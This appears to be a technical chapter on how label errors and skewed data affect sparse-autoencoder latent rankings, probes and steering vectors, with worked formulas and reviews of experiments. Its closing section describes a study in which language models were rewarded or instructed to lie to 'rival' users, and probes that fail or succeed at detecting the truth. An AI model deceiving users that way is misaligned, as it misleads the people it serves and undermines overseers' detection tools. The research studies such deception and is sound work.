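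van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, asked how much of this cost a better method could avoid. Their general lower bound treats 1,000 labels with 20% random flips as worth 600 correct ones, while the squared factor makes them worth 360. So some loss is unavoidable whatever the method, though the general bound allows a smaller one. For a simple comparison of averages, the squared factor follows directly from the standard error.

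Label errors matter more when more latents are compared. As the previous section showed, the best of 131,072 unrelated latents typically reaches an AUROC of about 0.75 by chance when there are 50 examples per group. Latent C scores well above that, at 0.92, but 20% contamination lowers its score to 0.75, about the same as the best unrelated latent. With 500 examples per group, the best unrelated latent reaches only 0.58 by chance, so C is easy to find again despite the contamination.

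Random label errors don't create false positives in a significance test. A latent unrelated to the concept has the same distribution in P and Q, so it has that distribution in both observed groups, whatever α and β are. The errors do make the test miss more of the latents related to the concept. In a list of fixed length, unrelated latents then replace the related ones that drop out.

### Standardised scores

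Contamination also changes the spread that the standardised mean difference divides by. A mixed group contains examples scattered around two averages instead of one, so it is usually more spread out than a pure one. If a latent has the same variance in true positives and true negatives, and the observed groups are of equal size, then

observed d = (1 − α − β)d / √(1 + g d²), where g = [α(1 − α) + β(1 − β)]/2.

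The contaminated score always rises with d, so the latents keep their ranking, but strong latents lose a larger share of their score. At 20% contamination on both sides, g is 0.16. Latent A falls 59%, from 2.67 to 1.09, and B falls about 40%, from 0.32 to 0.19. (B's variances are unequal, but the formula still holds when the groups are the same size and α = β.) At this level of contamination, no latent can score above 0.6/√0.16 = 1.5, however well it separates the true classes.

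If the variances differ and so do α and β, the order can change. Take α = 0.4 and β = 0, and two new latents:

- Latent D has a mean difference of 1, with a variance of 2 in true positives and 0 in true negatives, where it is never active. Its true d is 1.0.
- Latent E has a mean difference of 1.1 and a variance of 1 in both. Its true d is 1.1.

The observed values are 0.71 for D and 0.62 for E, so D now ranks first. The true negatives in the positive group all have the same value on D, which reduces D's spread in that group, but they vary on E as much as the true positives do. Since sparse latents often behave like D, one-sided contamination will tend to raise their position when features are ranked by d.

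### A labeller with 95% accuracy

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) warn in *An Average Classification Algorithm* that contamination rates differ from a labeller's error rates. An error rate is the share of truly positive examples, or of truly negative ones, that the labeller gets wrong. A contamination rate is the share of a labelled group that doesn't belong there, and it depends on how common the concept is.

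Suppose 1% of texts contain a concept, and a labeller finds 90% of them but also marks 5% of the other texts as positive. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 have the concept, and the labeller marks 90 of these and misses 10. The labeller also wrongly marks 495 of the other 9,900. The positive group therefore has 585 texts, of which only 15% have the concept. The mislabelled share is 0.846 in the positive group (α) and 10/9,415, or about 0.001, in the negative group (β).

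Although the labeller is right about 95% of the texts, the shrinkage factor is 0.153, and the comparison needs about 43 times as much data as it would with correct groups. A latent that detects the concept perfectly would have an observed AUROC of 0.58, below the 0.6 threshold.

Let π be the true share of positives, π̃ the share that the labeller marks as positive, ρ₊ the labeller's error rate on true positives and ρ₋ the rate on true negatives. The formulas that Menon and colleagues give for α and β then lead to

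1 − α − β = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × π(1 − π) / [π̃(1 − π̃)].

In the example, the first factor is 0.85 and the second is 0.18, so nearly all the damage comes from the concept being rare. False positives therefore matter far more than misses. If the labeller found all 100 texts but kept the 5% false-positive rate, the data requirement would fall only from 43 times to 35 times. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% while still missing 10 texts would reduce it to 2.4 times.

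Using a source in which the concept is common helps. If half the texts have the concept, the same labeller gives α = 0.053 and β = 0.095, and the requirement is only 1.4 times that for error-free labels. Discarding negatives until the two observed groups are the same size does not help, because 85% of the positive group is still mislabelled.

### Why a probe's threshold is more fragile

Ranking latents requires only an order, but a probe that makes yes-or-no decisions also needs a threshold. Cannings and colleagues analysed how label errors affect linear discriminant analysis, which classifies along the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class. They assumed normally distributed classes with the same Σ and labels that each flip with probability ρ below one half. The errors shorten the estimated difference of means and add a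 multiple of δδᵀ to the estimated covariance. Both changes rescale Σ⁻¹δ without changing its direction, so with enough data the probe finds the right direction. But its threshold is almost always wrong unless the two classes are equally common.

In one of their examples, 10% of cases are positive. Positives are centred at 1 and negatives at −1 along the relevant axis, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of the labels are flipped. The best threshold is 1.10. By their formula, training on the noisy labels moves the classifier's threshold to 2.01, and more data does not correct it. The overall error rises only from 7.0% to 8.6%, but the classifier misses 84% of actual positives instead of 54%.

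The threshold depends on how common the classes appear to be, the group averages and the spread within each group, and label errors distort all three. The difference of means uses only the averages, and random label errors scale all its components by the same factor, so its direction doesn't change.

Random label errors can also spoil a probe's direction. Van Rooyen and colleagues recount a construction by Long and Servedio with three points in a plane, all truly positive. A standard classifier restricted to lines through the origin gets all three right when the labels are correct. If the points are scaled suitably, even a very low rate of random flips makes it misclassify the point that carries half the weight, so it does no better than guessing. The result covers logistic regression, support vector machines and boosting. It is a worst case, and a sufficiently flexible classifier escapes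 it, but it shows that the result of Cannings and colleagues depends on the classes being bell-shaped.

By contrast, van Rooyen and colleagues show that classifying by the average of the examples, each weighted +1 or −1 by its label, is unaffected by such flips. The errors multiply this average by 1 − 2ρ without changing its direction. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that the corresponding loss function, which is linear in the classifier's output, is essentially the only convex loss with this property. If the error rates differ between the classes, the errors can change the direction of this average. The mean difference averages each group separately before subtracting, so the errors again only rescale the result, this time by 1 − α − β.

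### Correcting for known or estimated rates

If α and β are known, one can undo the shrinkage:

true mean difference = observed mean difference / (1 − α − β)

true AUROC = ½ + (observed AUROC − ½) / (1 − α − β)

Latent A's observed AUROC of 0.74 becomes 0.5 + 0.24/0.6 = 0.90 again. This helps when applying a fixed threshold or comparing latents across datasets with different contamination. It doesn't change the ranking within a dataset, and it doesn't make up for the missing data, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges the random error along with the score.

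One can also correct for label errors when training a probe. The usual method, which Scott and Zhang adapt to contamination rates, replaces the loss on each example with a combination of its losses under both labels. With 20% contamination in each group, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the observed label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. The average of this corrected loss over the label errors equals the loss with correct labels and the two classes weighted equally.

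Scott and Zhang also combine datasets of different quality, and minimise their error bound by weighting each dataset in proportion to n(1 − α − β)². A dataset with 1,000 examples per group and 1 − α − β = 0.9 gets a weight of 810, while one with 10,000 examples per group and 1 − α − β = 0.15 gets 225.

Some thresholds need no correction. Menon and colleagues show that contamination doesn't change which classifier has the lowest balanced error, the average of its error rates on the two classes. This classifier flags an example if its estimated probability of carrying a positive label exceeds the overall share of positive labels. For the rare concept above, the threshold would be 5.85% instead of 50%. Menon and colleagues also give evidence that balanced error is essentially the only measure of this kind that can be optimized without knowing the contamination rates.

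When the error rates are unknown, Menon and colleagues estimate them from the noisy labels alone. In the rare-concept example, a text that certainly lacks the concept still has a 5% chance of a positive label, and a text that certainly contains it has a 90% chance. A model that predicts the noisy label well should therefore give probabilities between 0.05 and 0.90, and the ends of this range give both error rates. With these rates and the share of positive labels, the formula gives α = 0.846, as before.

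The estimate is sensitive because it depends on the most extreme predictions, so Menon and colleagues suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles and a fresh sample. It also needs a flexible model, because ordinary logistic regression can output probabilities near 0 or 1 however noisy the labels are. Finally, it requires some clear-cut examples. If every text is somewhat ambiguous, many values of α and β fit the observed groups equally well. Blanchard and colleagues show that the standard solution then corresponds to the largest total contamination the data allow. A researcher who relies on it would overestimate the errors and overcorrect the scores.

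Checking a sample of labels by hand is often simpler. If 40 of 200 randomly chosen members of the positive group turn out to be wrong, α is about 0.20, with a standard error of 0.03. For a rare concept, β is hard to measure this way but too small to matter much. The 40 wrong examples can also be used to test the model's main assumption, which is that they should resemble a random sample of true negatives. If most of them are hotel lobbies, the errors no longer scale every latent's score by the same factor, and dividing by 1 − α − β will not recover the true scores.

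## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers measure the practical effect of label errors by corrupting a known share of a dataset's training labels and scoring the result on clean ones. These experiments have given conflicting results on whether SAE latents protect a probe from wrong labels. The results for steering directions fit the shrinkage formula well.

### Flipped labels on 113 datasets

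Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks range from detecting a phrase to judging whether a headline ran on the front page, all on concepts the researchers had named in advance. They expected SAEs to help when labels are unreliable. An activation vector in Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 numbers, so a probe trained on 1,024 texts has enough freedom to fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, while a probe on a few meaningful SAE latents has much less freedom to do so.

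Their SAE probe was a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 latents by mean difference, with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The baseline was a logistic regression on the model's activations, with an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them. They flipped a random share of the training labels, at 11 levels from 0 to 50%, and left the test labels clean.

Most of their other comparisons use a "quiver of arrows" procedure. For each task, the researchers pick whichever of five ordinary types of probe does best on validation data and record its test score. They then repeat the procedure with SAE probes added to the choices, and the change in test score measures what SAEs contribute. This requires validation data that resemble the test data, but in the label-noise experiment the validation labels were corrupted too. The researchers therefore compared two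 methods fixed beforehand, logistic regression on the model's activations and a probe on 128 latents from the 16,000-latent SAE.

Corrupted validation labels are less misleading than this suggests. Random flips pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the better of two methods still scores higher on average. The problem is precision. With 30% of labels flipped, a true gap of 0.02 between two methods shrinks to 0.008, while chance moves an AUROC based on 200 validation examples by about 0.04. (Two methods tested on the same examples share some of that chance variation.)

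The SAE probe did not do meaningfully better on average at any level of corruption. It had the higher test score on many individual datasets, but it did worse as the noise increased. The conclusion was the same with Llama-3.1-8B and a different family of SAEs.

The selection step probably did not cause the probe's poor performance, because the useful latents were probably still among the 128 selected. With 512 examples per group and few ties, an unrelated latent needs an AUROC about 0.05 away from 0.5 to reach the top 128 of 16,384 by chance. A latent with a true AUROC of 0.9 exceeds that distance until about 44% of the labels are wrong, and one with 0.7 does so until about 38% are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked latents by mean difference instead, but Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, note that adjusting for the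 latents' different scales in those experiments helped only for lists of fewer than 32 latents. The probe still had to learn 128 weights from wrong labels, and it lacked any information the SAE had failed to encode.

### An earlier result in the other direction

In an earlier post about the project, originally titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that SAE probes were more robust to wrong labels. Across over 60 datasets, SAE probes beat logistic regression on over 40% when 30% of the labels were flipped, and on over 60% when more were flipped.

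The post used a different SAE probe, with an L2 penalty and 100 latents from an SAE with one million latents. The researchers chose that SAE after seeing that it beat the ordinary methods most often on test data. Its advantage was largest on tasks that involve detecting whether a text contains a given phrase, for which a dedicated latent often exists.

Counting wins also exaggerates the trend. When half the labels are flipped, they carry no information, so both probes score at chance on average and each wins about half the time. A method that rarely wins with clean labels will therefore seem to catch up as the noise increases. The margins can also be large, because a probe trained on random labels may by luck score well above or below 0.5. The later paper avoids this problem by averaging the scores over all datasets.

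### Scarce, unbalanced and unfamiliar data

Adding SAE probes to the quiver brought no average improvement in the paper's other difficult conditions, in which the researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. With plentiful, balanced data, validation selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

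SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression in eight further tests on texts unlike the training texts, such as texts in another language. The living-room latent that reached an AUROC of 1.0 in English fell to 0.64 on French translations because it isn't active on the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight selected latents by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the French score by just 0.024. The latent for laboratory equipment, which o1 ranked last, had the highest French score of the eight, at 0.648.

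The choice of tokens mattered more. Using each latent's maximum over the whole text, instead of its value at the last token, raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes outperformed the competing method from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the competing method access to every token, using a probe that learns a weight for each token.

### Errors already in the data

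Unlike deliberate flips, the errors in real datasets usually aren't random. Kantamneni and colleagues found apparent labelling errors in CoLA, a widely used collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Latent 369585 in their largest SAE is active on ungrammatical text and predicts the labels with an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers examined sentences that activated it despite being labelled "grammatical", and many were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

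They then had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,000 random sentences, and took the majority vote as the correct label. By this standard, 25% of CoLA's labels are wrong. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement when they asked native speakers.

The 25% figure is probably too high. The prompt that Subhash and Josh printed told the models to approve a sentence only if it was both grammatical and correctly punctuated. The panel also rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is grammatical, with the verb phrase moved to the front.

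The researchers trained three classifiers on the original labels: a logistic regression on the model's activations, a probe on 128 latents, and a classifier that used only latent 369585. All three were about equally accurate when judged by the panel's verdicts on new sentences, and no more accurate than CoLA's own labels. But on the sentences where the panel overruled CoLA, the single-latent classifier was the most accurate, the 128-latent probe came second, and the logistic regression was well behind both.

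The test's design accounts for some of that ordering. A classifier that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would get every overruled sentence wrong, so the test favours classifiers that fit their training labels less closely. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the single latent must have made more mistakes on the other sentences. For example, a classifier that gets 60% of the overruled quarter and 80% of the rest right is 75% accurate overall, the same as CoLA's labels.

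A classifier with one input has very little capacity to fit labelling errors, which makes it useful for finding suspicious labels. A plain logistic regression probe can find them too. It gave "In front of them happen" a 93% chance of being ungrammatical, although CoLA lists the sentence as grammatical.

A latent can also expose a flaw in a dataset whose labels are all correct. In a set of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, latent 105150 predicted the author with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It could do this because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the researchers had recorded activations at the last token. The latent's description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would not have led anyone to the problem. Here too, the same clue was available from the ordinary probe, whose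 highest scores over 2.8 million tokens of general text were mostly on punctuation.

### Two results that favour sparse features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found a large advantage for sparse features in image classification. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They replaced a share of the training labels with other classes chosen at random. They compared the network's ordinary features with SAE latents and with features from a second network, trained to produce no negative feature values, which also makes features sparse.

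| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE latents | Non-negative features | Equivalent flips with two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 5% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 63.8% | 15% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% | 30% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% | 45% |

(A chart in the same paper gives 34.4% and 45.9% for the first two entries in the last row.)

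The last column follows from the contamination rates. With 90% wrong labels, an image keeps its correct label 10% of the time and gets any particular wrong label 0.9% of the time. For one class against all the others, α is 0.9 and β is about 0.009, so 1 − α − β is 0.091. Two equal groups have the same value of 1 − α − β when about 45% of the labels are flipped. The noise was therefore within the range that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, so its level alone can't explain the different result.

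Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, using a toy model in which each example is labelled with the stronger of two concepts. A pure feature records the first concept, and a mixed feature records the first minus the second. They measure separability by dividing the difference between the class averages by the product of the two standard deviations. The mixed feature scores higher with clean labels (10.2 against 6.2), but the pure feature scores higher once 25% or more of the labels are flipped.

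Their formula for how much the mean difference shrinks is the same 1 − α − β in another notation, and it applies equally to both features. The reversal comes from the separability measure, which depends on a feature's units, so doubling all of a feature's values halves its score. The standardised difference d has no units, and on that measure the mixed feature still scores higher when 40% of the labels are flipped, at about 0.33 against 0.25. This theory therefore doesn't explain the accuracy gap in the table.

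The second favourable result comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to filter personal data out of messages to its AI agent. The researchers ran messages through Llama-3.1-8B and trained classifiers to mark each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. To test the effect of label noise, they deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data. Classifiers that used SAE latents generally did better than those that used the model's activations, in both English and Japanese. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result because it is an interpretability company and its partner went on to deploy the SAE probes.

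The errors were also milder than one might assume from the percentages. The researchers only changed labels from one class of personal data to another, so a phone number could be labelled as an email address but never as harmless text. Every label was therefore still correct about whether a token was personal data. One of Goodfire's two performance measures also counts a prediction as fully correct when the probe names the wrong class of personal data.

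### Sources of the disagreement

Both favourable studies gave the classifier all the latents, about 2,000 in the image study and 33,000 at Goodfire, rather than selecting some by comparing groups. They therefore tested whether latents are good inputs for a classifier when labels are wrong, while Kantamneni and colleagues tested selection and classification together. This difference probably matters less than the strength of the rival method, since most good latents should still be selected even when many labels are flipped.

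Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, show how much an untuned baseline can distort such a comparison. They trained probes on 5,000 images from ten classes, using features from frozen networks. With 40% of the labels wrong and a standard penalty, a probe on all 1,280 features of the EfficientNet-B0 network reached only 49% accuracy. Restricting the probe to the 60 directions along which the features vary most raised accuracy to 85%. Random sets of directions gave between 40% and 75% of the improvement, depending on the network, so much of the gain came from giving the probe fewer inputs.

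But the restriction was unnecessary. When Wang and Zhang used 1,000 clean validation examples to tune the penalty, the probe on all the features reached 85.9%, compared with 85.3% for the tuned probe on fewer directions. The tuned full probe also scored higher in the five other combinations of network and noise level. Zhang and colleagues describe no such tuning for their classifier, so a stronger penalty might have removed much of the difference in their table. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths for each probe, and their result suggests that sparse features add little once the probe they are compared with has a suitable penalty. However, a practitioner without any clean labels may find it hard to choose one.

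Goodfire's label-noise tests also put probes on raw activations at a disadvantage, but in a different way. Most of the tests used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each split the data on one input at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, where a concept is often spread over many inputs. Goodfire had found that random forests worked best on latents and that XGBoost, another tree method, worked best on raw activations. In the noise tests, only the Japanese activation probe used XGBoost, so the other activation probes used a classifier better suited to latents.

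The tasks also differ. Goodfire classified single tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues classified whole texts from their last token, where a latent for a phone number earlier in the text may no longer be active. Goodfire suggests other reasons for its overall results, including its relatively small SAE, the Japanese text and the shift from synthetic training data to real messages. Japanese can't be the main reason for the robustness to label noise, since the latents also did better in English. Testing a tuned logistic regression and a selected list of latents on Goodfire's data would help settle the matter.

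### Corrupted steering data

Anderson and colleagues corrupted the data used to compute steering vectors for six behaviours, including power-seeking, survival instinct and resistance to correction, in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each dataset had 1,000 contrastive pairs, each a question with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means from 800 pairs, then used the other 200 to measure how much it raised the model's preference for answers showing the behaviour.

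They corrupted the training pairs in three ways:

- replacing some pairs with strings of random characters;
- swapping the positive and negative answers within some pairs;
- replacing some pairs with pairs for a different behaviour, which they call coordinated corruption.

Averaging over the pairs gives the expected effect of each type of corruption. Let v be the clean steering vector, w the vector for the other behaviour and ε the share of corrupted pairs. On average, random text adds nothing to the difference between the groups, so the result is (1 − ε)v. Swapping labels makes both α and β equal to ε, which gives (1 − 2ε)v. Coordinated corruption gives (1 − ε)v + εw, which points in a new direction unless v and w are parallel.

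The table applies these formulas to two behaviours whose vectors are equally long and have a cosine similarity of −0.67, the value Anderson and colleagues measured between coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Lengths in the table are measured along the original direction, as a fraction of the clean vector's length.

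| Corrupted pairs | Random text: length | Swapped answers: length | Other behaviour: length | Other behaviour: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5° |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 13° |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 24° |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 42° |

The experiments match this pattern. Random text and swapped answers both shortened the vector and hardly turned it, but swapping shortened it much more. Random text had little effect on steering even at 40% corruption, while swapping clearly damaged it beyond about 20%. At each of these levels, the vector keeps 60% of its original length. Coordinated corruption changed the vector's length and also turned it towards the other behaviour.

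Overall, steering tolerated corruption of 10–20% of the pairs. This may be because, as the table shows, the vector keeps at least 60% of its length at these rates and turns by no more than about 13°. In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues rotated the vector by chosen angles and found that steering weakened as the angle grew, but worked over a range of directions.

The loss of length is easy to repair. Anderson and colleagues tuned the steering strength only once, on the clean vector. With 20% of the answers swapped, multiplying the vector by 1/0.6 restores its expected length, and retuning the strength does this without requiring the error rate. Rescaling cannot undo a rotation. Coordinated corruption can also be harder to notice, because steering may still change the intended behaviour while also changing the second behaviour. The injected pairs usually steered the second behaviour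 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but in some cases they did not in the Mistral and OLMo models.

### Replacing the mean

When a few bad examples distort an average, one remedy is to give them less weight. Anderson and colleagues tried several robust estimators and had the most success with one that Lee and Valiant published in 2022. It starts from the ordinary mean, marks out a central region, reduces the weight of points outside it according to their distance, and averages again. Anderson and colleagues applied it to the positive and negative groups separately and subtracted the results.

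On clean data this changed almost nothing. With up to 30% random text, it steered as well as a vector computed from the clean pairs alone. With swapped answers it came close, restoring much of the vector's lost length but hardly changing its angle. It also removed most of the damage from injected behaviours that pointed roughly the opposite way.

The estimator works less well when the two behaviours are similar. The vectors for wealth-seeking and power-seeking have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so their examples overlap and distance from the centre doesn't reliably identify the mislabelled ones. When the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the estimator gave less weight to the genuine examples, and its vector was closer to power-seeking than the one from the ordinary difference of means. However, mixing in a similar behaviour does less damage to begin with,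 and the added pairs sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour.

Most of the other estimators gave nearly the same vector as the ordinary mean. One that looks for outliers to remove often found none. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the activations don't follow the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume, and that 800 examples are few for vectors with thousands of dimensions. Even with 8,068 training pairs, corruption did similar damage and the Lee–Valiant estimator still repaired only part of it, although the results varied less between runs.

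A steering vector can also point in the wrong direction when every label is correct. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested ten concepts from AxBench with training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A steering vector based on simple averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic's direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Using known topic labels to remove the topic's direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. A robust mean would probably not help, because the outliers it would give less weight to are the 10% of examples on other topics.

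## When the label tracks something other than the intended concept

Real labellers rarely make random errors. If they mistake hotel lobbies for living rooms, the mislabelled examples in the positive group share features, and comparing the groups selects those features along with the concept's.

### A third kind of text

Suppose a share ε of the positive group comes from a third kind of text, R. The rest are true positives, P, and the negative group contains only true negatives, Q. If a latent's averages over the three kinds are μP, μQ and μR, its mean difference is

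m₊ − m₋ = (1 − ε)(μP − μQ) + ε(μR − μQ).

Random errors are the case where R has the same distribution as Q. The second term is then zero, and every score shrinks by the same factor. Otherwise a latent gains ε times its own difference between R and Q, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. (Steering vectors turn towards a second behaviour for the same reason when its pairs get into the training data.)

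Suppose 20% of the texts labelled as being about living rooms are actually about hotel lobbies (ε = 0.2). A latent for living rooms averages 1 higher in true positives than in negatives and has the same average in lobby texts as in negatives, so it scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A latent for hotels has the same average in living-room texts as in negatives but averages 5 higher in lobby texts, so it scores 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and ranks first. In general, the irrelevant latent ranks above the relevant one if its difference is more than (1 − ε)/ε times as large. This threshold is 19 times at 5% contamination, 4 times at 20% and 1.5 times at 40%.

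More data makes this mistake more likely. If the two latents vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of text, the hotel latent ranks first about 74% of the time with 100 examples per group, 98% with 1,000 and practically always with 10,000. Testing on held-out examples from the same labeller will produce the same wrong ranking.

AUROC gives some protection, because it doesn't depend on how large the hotel latent's values are. Even a latent that separates lobbies perfectly from everything else can't score above ½ + ε/2, which is 0.6 at ε = 0.2. The living-room latent scores (1 − ε) times its true AUROC plus ε/2, so it still scores higher than the hotel latent if its true AUROC is above 0.625. At ε = 0.4 its true AUROC would need to be above 0.83, and at ε = 0.5 even a perfect living-room latent could only tie with a perfect lobby latent.

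A researcher who suspects that some lobby texts were mislabelled as positive can remove their effect without finding the mislabelled ones, by making lobby texts the same share ε of the negative group. The μR terms then cancel in the subtraction, leaving (1 − ε)(μP − μQ), and the hotel latent scores zero.

### Errors on borderline cases

Not every non-random error does this much harm. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied labellers whose error rate varies from one example to the next. Let η be the probability that a given text truly has the concept, ρ₊ the chance that the labeller gets this text wrong if it does, and ρ₋ the chance if it doesn't. The probability of a positive label is then

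η̃ = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η).

Suppose one text has a 0.9 probability of being truly positive (η = 0.9), and the labeller errs on texts like it 40% of the time. Another has η = 0.7, and the labeller never errs on texts like it. The first gets a positive label with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 and the second with probability 0.70, so their order reverses, but both remain above one half. Menon and colleagues prove that the best yes-or-no classifier stays the same if, for every text, the error rates for true positives and true negatives (ρ₊ and ρ₋) are equal and below one half.

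For the order to survive, errors must be most common on texts that are truly ambiguous and become rarer as texts get clearer. The gap between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate must also not grow as texts look more positive. These conditions are plausible for a careful human annotator. In one test on handwritten sixes and sevens, the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, mostly those of digits near the boundary, and a simple linear classifier was still right on 94% of clean test digits. (They had first removed digits that no straight boundary could separate clearly.)

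A labeller who labels every lobby as a living room violates these conditions, because the error rate on lobbies is 100%. The theorems also concern classifiers that can use all the information in a text. They guarantee that a score close to the best possible on the noisy labels is also close to the best possible on clean ones. Most single latents score far below the best possible, so noisy labels can still change which of two latents ranks higher.

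### When the examples share a topic

Correctly labelled groups can still be misleading. Suppose 90% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative texts are about sport, and a latent has the value 5 on sports texts and 0 on others. Its mean difference is (0.9 − 0.2) × 5 = 3.5. Its AUROC is ½ + (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.85, so switching to AUROC no longer helps much.

The topic-skew experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, in which the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, had this structure. Removing the topic's direction requires topic labels, but the method the paper proposes needs only labelled examples of other concepts:

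1. Average the activations for each concept, and average those averages to get a common centre. The starting vector δ runs from the centre to the target concept's average.
2. For each concept c, compute a matrix Sc that records how far its examples lie from the centre, on average, in every direction. (It is the average of hhᵀ, where h is an example's activation vector minus the centre.)
3. Subtract r times the average of the other concepts' matrices from the target's, where r is a chosen weight.
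4. Keep the k directions in which the result is largest, and project δ onto them.

For example, suppose the target's examples have a mean squared distance from the centre of 4 along the concept's direction and 9 along the topic's, while the other concepts' examples, which cover many topics, have 1 and 10. With r = 1, subtracting gives 3 for the concept's direction and −1 for the topic's. The method therefore keeps the concept's direction and drops the topic's, even though the target's examples are further from the centre along the topic's direction.

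On the skewed data, this vector scored 0.543, which is 88% of the method's score on balanced data and not far below the 0.583 reached with known topic labels. Its cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.071, compared with 0.849 for the uncorrected vector. In a separate test, five to ten other concepts were enough to get most of the benefit. The approach depends on those concepts' examples varying in topic. If the whole collection has the same skew, the data provide no way to identify the topic as a nuisance. Because the experiment measured steering, it does not show whether a similar penalty would improve a ranked list of latents.

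### Aliased labels

At 90% skew, some examples still separate the topic from the concept. When none do, the labels are aliased, meaning that two properties have the same value on every example, so no contrast score can distinguish them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) builds a game designed to produce this. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the other bit.

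| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A developer who has not yet caught a model lying has only data equivalent to the ally trials, where the labels for "the bit is 1" and "the prescribed answer is 1" are identical. Training a probe for truth therefore gives the same result as training one for the prescribed answer, and every latent gets the same contrast score for both. On rival trials the two properties are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

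The main version of the game assigns two new letters to the values 0 and 1 in every trial, to keep the prescribed answer distinct from the symbol the model outputs. Some models learned to deceive rivals through reinforcement learning that rewarded false answers to them, and others were instructed to deceive. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials and another on ally and rival trials, then tested both on held-out rival trials. The table shows AUROC for the true bit at the final layer.

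| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first probe detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. Its score of 0.006 for the truth doesn't show that the model had erased or hidden the truth, since the second probe detects it in the same activations. The models in the last two rows hadn't learned the game and gave all rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In those models, the probe trained on ally trials did follow the truth. The ally trials alone can't show whether a given probe will follow the truth or the prescribed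 answer.

Ordinary validation doesn't reveal it either. In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under a reference prompt with one trained under a variant of that prompt. Both classified the variant's held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, the reference-prompt probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the variant-prompt probe had 0.080.

Even a few rival trials begin to separate the two properties. If a share r of the trials are rivals, a latent that perfectly follows the prescribed answer has an AUROC of 1 − r for the truth, while one that perfectly follows the truth still has an AUROC of 1.0. At r = 0.5, the first latent does no better than chance.

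The comparison between the two probes has some weaknesses. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the other about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. Sample size is unlikely to explain the reversal, though, because a shortage of examples would normally pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.006. A more serious problem is that the prompt contains the bit, so the second probe may only be reading a copy of it.

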